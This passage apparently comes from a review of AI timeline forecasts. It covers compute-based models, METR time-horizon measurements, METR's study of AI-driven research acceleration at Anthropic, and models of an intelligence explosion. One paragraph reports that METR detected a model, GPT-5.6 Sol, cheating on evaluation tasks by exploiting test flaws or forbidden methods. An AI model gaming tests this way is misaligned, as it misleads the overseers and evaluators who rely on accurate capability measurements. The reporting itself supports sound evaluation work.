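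Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, including that more computation would keep producing better AI, but that one bad estimate ruined the forecast. That is a fair assessment of her inputs. The new method of building AI that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared so far, although he was right that 2050 would come to seem too late.

Nobody yet knows whether the anchors were sound. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with many forecasters' current views, but those forecasters could also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. It leaves open whether they cancel out because of good design or luck.

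Better forecasts of the inputs might have helped, but they are hard to make. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters estimated future spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put these estimates into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, a much later timeline than Cotra's own forecast. By 2023, new data had shown some of the estimates to be inaccurate, even though the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers.

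Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified a related weakness. Cotra gave a range for the requirement but used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Using ranges for those too would have widened the forecast and raised the probability of early dates, which the model put at only 8% by 2030.

### An illustration: what happens when growth slows

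Suppose that the largest training run in mid-2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Computation grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x a year. (These are round numbers for illustration, and the requirements below assume 2025 algorithms, so they are not directly comparable with Cotra's.)

With growth of 15x a year, it takes 2.8 years to reach a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the starting point. Reaching 10^36 FLOP, a million times more, takes 7.9 years. If growth continued at that rate, an error of a factor of a million in the requirement would change the forecast date by only about five years.

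If growth drops to 1.5x a year after four years, effective compute will have reached about 2.5 × 10^31 by the time it slows. The lower requirement will already have been met, so its date does not change. The higher one is 40,000 times larger than effective compute at that point, and reaching it at 1.5x a year takes another 26 years, or 30 in total. The table gives the number of years from mid-2025 until each requirement is met, for different slowdown dates.

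| Requirement (FLOP) | No slowdown | Slowdown after 6 years | Slowdown after 4 years | Slowdown after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| 10^32 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 18.7 |
| 10^34 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 30.1 |
| 10^36 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 30.1 | 41.5 |

For a requirement of 10^36, a slowdown in year two instead of year six moves the date by almost 23 years. Even once growth has slowed, a requirement three times larger adds less than three years. The exact requirement therefore matters less than when the slowdown comes, and whether AI crosses the threshold before it does. (A large enough error in the requirement still matters. With these numbers, making it ten times larger has the same effect as a slowdown one year earlier.)

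This is why forecasts based on computing power tend to take the form "soon or much later". Suppose a forecaster is very unsure how much effective compute is required and gives a 5% chance to each factor of ten. At 15x a year, effective compute grows by a little more than one factor of ten annually, so each year carries about a 6% chance of reaching the requirement. At 1.5x a year, it takes nearly six years to grow tenfold, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.9%. The probability is therefore concentrated in the years of fast growth, with a long, thin tail afterwards, even if the forecaster sees nothing special about those years except how quickly developers are adding computation.

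### Current growth rates

Estimates of growth in training computation are fairly close. Astral Codex Ten takes 3.6x a year from Epoch AI, which is at the low end, while Crox takes 4–5x from Epoch AI's trend data. The illustration's starting point implies about 5.5x a year since GPT-3. Using a total of 10.7x instead of 15x would delay the 10^36 date by only about a year if growth continued.

The algorithmic gain is less certain because researchers infer it from how much computation different models need to reach the same performance, and the result depends on the task they choose. Without a slowdown, the illustration would reach 10^36 in 6.3 years if the gain were 6x a year instead of 3x, and in 5.5 years if it were 10x. Faster algorithmic progress would matter much more after growth in computation slowed, provided that the algorithmic progress continued.

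Algorithmic progress might not continue at the same pace if growth in computation slows, because researchers need computation to test new ideas and some improvements only show up in large models. The illustration's drop to 1.5x a year assumes that algorithmic progress slows as well, and its long delay depends heavily on this assumption. If computation grew only 1.4x a year after year four but algorithms still improved 3x a year, the combined growth would be 4.2x a year, and reaching the 10^36 requirement would take about 11 years instead of 30.

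### Limits from money, power and chips

Most of the growth in computation comes from higher spending, which cannot outgrow the economy for long. Spending on the largest training runs grows about 2.5x a year, according to Crox's figures. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest in five years would cost about $100 billion. Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP would now be roughly $300 billion for the United States.

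Epoch AI (2026) reported that AI companies' combined revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars a year in 2025, and that they were building individual data centres that each cost about as much. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's 2020 spending projection was fairly close and more or less predicted this building boom. But the more companies already spend, the less room they have to keep multiplying their spending. They can keep raising it for a while if investors expect large profits, but would find this harder if better models stopped bringing in more revenue.

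Power may become a constraint at about the same time. If computation grows 5x a year and chips become 1.4x more energy-efficient, electricity use grows about 3.6x a year. At that rate, the power needed for a training run would rise from 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States, in five and a half years. Developers can spread training over several sites or let it run for longer, but they can't do either indefinitely.

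Better chips help with both problems, but only slowly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expect the cost and energy efficiency of computing hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years, or 1.36x a year. They see no real successor to the transistor, and existing chips are approaching physical limits. Cotra also considered new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers, which could eventually bring larger gains.

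Redwood Research (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, expected growth in computation to start slowing around 2029. Crox thought it could continue at its current pace only until about 2030. Both are judgements about what companies will be willing and able to build, and a difference of a few years would matter a great deal. Growth could last longer if AI starts to earn far more money or speed up research.

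### The argument for less than 1% by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI forecasts. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%. Neither researcher is hostile to AI, and Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" uses a very demanding definition of transformative AGI. By 2043, AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and already be in use on a large scale. The paper lists ten steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

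| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
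| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. Even if every step had a 79% chance, the total would be only 10%.

Multiplying these probabilities is valid even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each number is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took care over this. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does, but also faces a higher risk of war and regulation.

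People can easily underestimate how much early successes should raise the probability of later ones. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that it requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of success if AI is easy and 20% if it is hard. The chance that all five succeed is about 16%, whereas multiplying together the 50% chance that each step has in advance gives only about 3%. Success at the first step suggests that AI is easy, which raises the chance of success at the second to 68%. After four successes, the chance for the fifth is close to 80%.

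Progress on one item in the list may also make others more likely. Algorithms good enough to match a human worker would probably be cheaper to run as well, and AI that learns quickly would help engineers to develop robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this, but they doubt that AI could speed up chip development much. The 16% probability they give for running costs falling low enough depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

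Progress on the first steps since 2023 has been better than forecast. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on tests by the evaluation organisation METR, describes AI systems in early 2026 as able to do tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a day. But raising the probability of each of the first two steps to 100% increases the overall probability only to 1.7%, because the forecast depends much more on costs, robots and factories.

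In late 2024, METR found that leading AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours on a set of AI research problems, at roughly a tenth of the cost. This is evidence against the low figure for running costs, although an AI that could do every job might need far more computation. Chip and power production has also grown quickly, as the new data centres show, but it would have to grow much further if AI needs as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think is likely.

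No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has derailed AI development so far, but only three years have passed. If the risks were spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three would raise the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to about 44%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risks of war and regulation to increase as AGI gets closer, so 44% is probably too high.

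The figure is low in large part because of the definition. AI that could do the work of AI researchers wouldn't need robots and might not need an enormous increase in chip production, and a leading company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. Removing those three steps and leaving the other numbers alone raises the chance by 2043 from 0.4% to about 9%. Setting the first two steps to 100% as well would raise it to 38%, with only the five possible derailments left.

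## Measurements of AI systems and of AI laboratories

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to assume how much AI capability a given amount of computation will produce. Forecasters can avoid that assumption by testing AI systems directly and extending the trend in the results. They mostly use the time horizon, a measure from METR. In 2026 METR also examined one AI company's internal data to see whether AI was already speeding up AI research.

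### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. The time people take serves as the measure of a task's difficulty. AI systems usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at much longer ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

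Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.5 each time a task's length doubles. On a 19-hour task, four times the 50% horizon, the model would succeed about 31% of the time. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the AI may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

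The choice of success rate greatly affects how models compare. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows from H₀ to H₁ in d × log₂(H₁/H₀) months. METR first estimated, in 2025, that horizons doubled about every seven months. Progress has since been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

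Suppose a forecaster expects automated research once AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months, in summer 2028. If each takes seven months, it gets there after about four years, in spring 2030.

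Other choices move the date by a year or more. Assuming that automated research requires a horizon ten times longer adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Using the 80% horizon has a similar effect. Naam puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview, so reaching 2,000 hours would take nine doublings. At four months per doubling, the date becomes spring 2029.

The doubling time could change too. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months. If each took 10% more time instead, seven would take 38 months.

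### Long tasks, cheating and judgement

The starting point of 16 hours is uncertain. METR's original set contains few tasks that long, and METR regards higher measurements as unreliable. Once a system succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the results give little indication of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. This was already a problem with Opus 4.5, whose range of possible horizons extended beyond 20 hours. METR attributed this to limited test data.

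Cheating makes the horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them as failures. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

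A more basic doubt is which horizon corresponds to automated research. Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. Such training is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

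Models have made some progress on this kind of work. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, whereas newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, AI could reach a 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks and still be unable to run a research programme.

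### Broader measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score, so analysts can compare systems evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in this index and three other measures. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to some of the past results and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. This reduces the risk of choosing a flexible curve that merely fits noise.

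Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so acceleration in the METR measure means that the doubling time has shortened.

Epoch AI has also estimated that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months. This matches the recent trend in METR's horizons but only weakly confirms it, because the rule of thumb comes from the same models.

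Forecasters use this relationship to estimate horizons that are too long for METR to measure. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relationship holds for models beyond the tested range.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this might speed up progress for a while without making it accelerate indefinitely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is similarly cautious about the jump in scores with Mythos Preview. It could have been due to chance, to Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or to a larger increase in training computation than Anthropic could repeat.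 Todd expected an 80% horizon of around six hours. Naam's version of the chart shows four hours, which is about two months of progress behind Todd's figure.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure of intelligence that does not depend on a set of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. The company's figures, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, show a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which fits with an acceleration in 2026.

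Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model was far more capable. OpenAI measures perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so the measurement doesn't reflect the later training that produced most of the gains in that period. Companies also divide up text and choose their data differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

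### METR's study of Anthropic

Tests of public models cannot show how fast a company is improving the models it has not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training computation, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

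In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The company's scores rose after October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, a pace of about two years of progress per year. Other estimates come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with its models, and from different ways of analysing the test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) report several of these estimates.

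| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before | As given by |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5x | Zvi |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) | Zvi |
| Range across ways of analysing the tests | 1.1–2.9x | Lorica |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4x | Lorica |
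| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (possibly 1.3x or 3x) | Zvi |

METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. A few points at the end of a series can change its slope considerably, so later models could easily move the estimate in either direction. But if the acceleration is recent, we would expect to see it in the newest models.

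The drop to 1.4x matters more for forecasts about AI as a whole. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. If so, progress in the world's best AI systems has accelerated less than Anthropic's scores suggest.

METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. For example, AI might take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence that a lack of algorithmic ideas, computation or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the report came out.

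### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Training computation could still have been growing quickly, but no faster than before. Increased spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that much of the speed-up came from faster increases in inputs such as spending. Their work does not establish how much AI contributed.

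Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Even if the answers were right, the company as a whole might not progress 12 times as fast. If staff work takes up 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, making the staff 12 times faster would make the project only about twice as fast.

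Code output raises the same problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models, assuming that a line of code was as useful and concise as before. All the models implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

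Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its research AI does. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. In a post that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

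Such dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while a logistic curve through them reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

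Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is evidence that OpenAI considers the model useful for research, but it does not show how much faster the research is going.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own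 analysis "in the coming weeks".

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR can at least disagree with Anthropic in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do, however, give it access to their models.

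METR (2026) found in May that a risk report Anthropic had written in February did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk report relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, drew a similar objection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Based on the November study, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold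 for "dramatic acceleration".

As recently as September, when METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it was still trying to establish whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research and whether the new model would do so. METR had ten working days of access to the model for its tests, which included a competition to train a small language model quickly. Zvi says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration when it later saw the internal data, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding.

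### Success rates on real work

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at internal tasks. Naam calculates that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the AI's tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

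Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also messier, with unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the result. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

A gap of this size makes the forecast date later but does not by itself rule out rapid progress. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings. Starting from October 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2034 if it doubled every seven. The forecast date for the same target was spring 2029 when the starting point was Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks and the doubling time was four months.

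More importantly, Naam claims that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and even 2034 could be too early.

Four months is a short period, though, and the mix of tasks may have changed. METR can give every model the same tasks, whereas employees choose which tasks to give a model. If they give better models harder or vaguer work, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. OpenAI's data would be more informative if the company regularly tested new models on a fixed sample of old requests.

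Low success rates on real tasks are also compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. A researcher who uses AI as an assistant can check its work, correct it and try again, so even an unreliable system can save a lot of time. Replacing researchers would require AI that could notice and correct its own mistakes over much longer projects.

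## Models of AI speeding up AI research

AI that saves researchers time speeds up AI progress, but progress may then settle at the new pace. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough to the next round of research. The forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 rely heavily on forecasters' models of this feedback loop.

### The condition for a software-only explosion

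Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. But as they use up the easy improvements, the remaining ones take more work. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Let A be software efficiency and I the total research effort so far, so that A = I^r. The effort added each year is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. It follows that:

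growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, software improves at a rising rate, as in hyperbolic growth. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
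| Third | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth | 8.5 months | 12 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24.0 months |
| First ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

With r at 1.2, software efficiency would mathematically become infinite after about nine years, which is an explosion but a slow one compared with the 2027 forecasts. A sudden explosion requires a larger r or a shorter first doubling. With r at 2, the first ten doublings take 3.3 years if the first takes twelve months, and 13 months if it takes four.

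Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. But the paper's list of estimates of algorithmic progress for the most advanced models ranges from 2.5x to 10x a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.1 if research effort tripled. Research effort is uncertain too, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

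Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether automating AI research would cause a software-only explosion, one that needs no extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that this work and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and others suggest that software progress does not accelerate when the number of researchers stays constant. An explosion therefore requires AI to add research effort. The record of human research provides little evidence of how much AI would add.

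### Limits from experiments and training time

In the example above, twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research effort, but in practice they would also need computing power to test their ideas. If doubling the researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only about half (a factor of 2^0.6), progress accelerates only when 0.6 × r > 1, or r > 1.67. With r at 1.2, each doubling now takes 18% longer than the one before, and there is no explosion.

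More efficient software might ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But if thinking harder cannot make up for a lack of experiments, each extra AI researcher adds less than the one before, and the 0.6 shrinks towards zero. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

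Developers also have to train new models before they benefit from better algorithms, and this takes time however many researchers they have. With r at 1.2 and no other limits, the thirteenth doubling would take three months. If training required at least three months per doubling, the acceleration would stop there. Software would keep improving 16-fold a year, but this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

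### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback loop to Cotra's forecast. AI that is not yet transformative already does some of the research, so effective compute grows faster as it approaches the requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox later corrected the model's estimates of current progress, which moved the date by about another ten years, roughly as much as adding the loop had.

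The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, from April 2025, relied on a software-only explosion. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who considers such an explosion likely, argues that AI might plausibly do all research engineering within a few years. Humans working without AI might then need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research, but they would need less time with AI doing the engineering. If research went five times faster on average, for example, they would need one year.

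In December 2025 the group published a more detailed model, the AI Futures Model, which repeats a cycle:

1. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
4. The results improve its software, which makes its AI more capable, as do larger training runs.
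5. The more capable AI supplies more coding labour and better research taste.

The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the automated coder milestone. In the second, its research taste improves until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The third is an intelligence explosion, which leads to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and eventually to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans.

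Research taste matters so much because computing power for experiments becomes the main limit once coding is fast, and better taste gets more progress out of the same chips. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland assumed in August that a top researcher's taste was worth 4 times the median researcher's, up from 3.7.

The model extends this scale far beyond humans. If a top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets four times as much from each experiment, AI that is nine standard deviations above the median gets 4³, or 64, times as much. With Lifland's earlier figure, the result would be 51. Nobody has observed a researcher that good, and experiments 64 times better than those a typical researcher would choose may not exist.

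### How the model gets a date for the automated coder

The model requires an estimate of how capable an automated coder must be. At first the group used only METR's time horizons, but it was unsure which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. In August it added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The group gives coding uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means AI is no help, so the simplest extrapolation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimates: an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

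The inputs are hard to estimate. The group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date to November 2027. With Kokotajlo's doubling time, the date would be spring 2030 if today's uplift were 1.04, the low end of METR's results. METR thought those results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

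All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views.

In August the group also began to simulate the time needed to train a new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and Halstead also made their own adjustments. Lifland expected shortages of training data to delay the automated coder somewhat, but he made the later stages faster because the forecasting model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Halstead was worried about unforeseen delays, so he set a six-month minimum for the step from automated coder to TED-AI in a quarter of the model's runs.

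### Changes in the forecast before November 2026

The AI 2027 scenario went from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recount in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. This was never the group's median forecast. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028, and other members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

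| Published | Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
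| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | SAR | 2027 |

The December dates come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese article by 一色 on the revision. Press reports presented the change as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030".

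But slower progress explained only a small part of the change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a three-to-five-year shift in the date for full coding automation to improvements in the model. The size of the shift also depended on the forecaster. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog described it as a move from 2027 to 2031, one author replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

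The reader had attributed the change to more conservative estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate that research. The author said he was eager for real data on this speedup, which would let the group check the model.

Time horizons had grown faster than the AI Futures Project expected, so in the April revision Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

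The August medians were a little over two years apart, but the late ends of the distributions differed much more. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. All three gave about a 10% chance of one by mid-2027.

### The revision of November 2026

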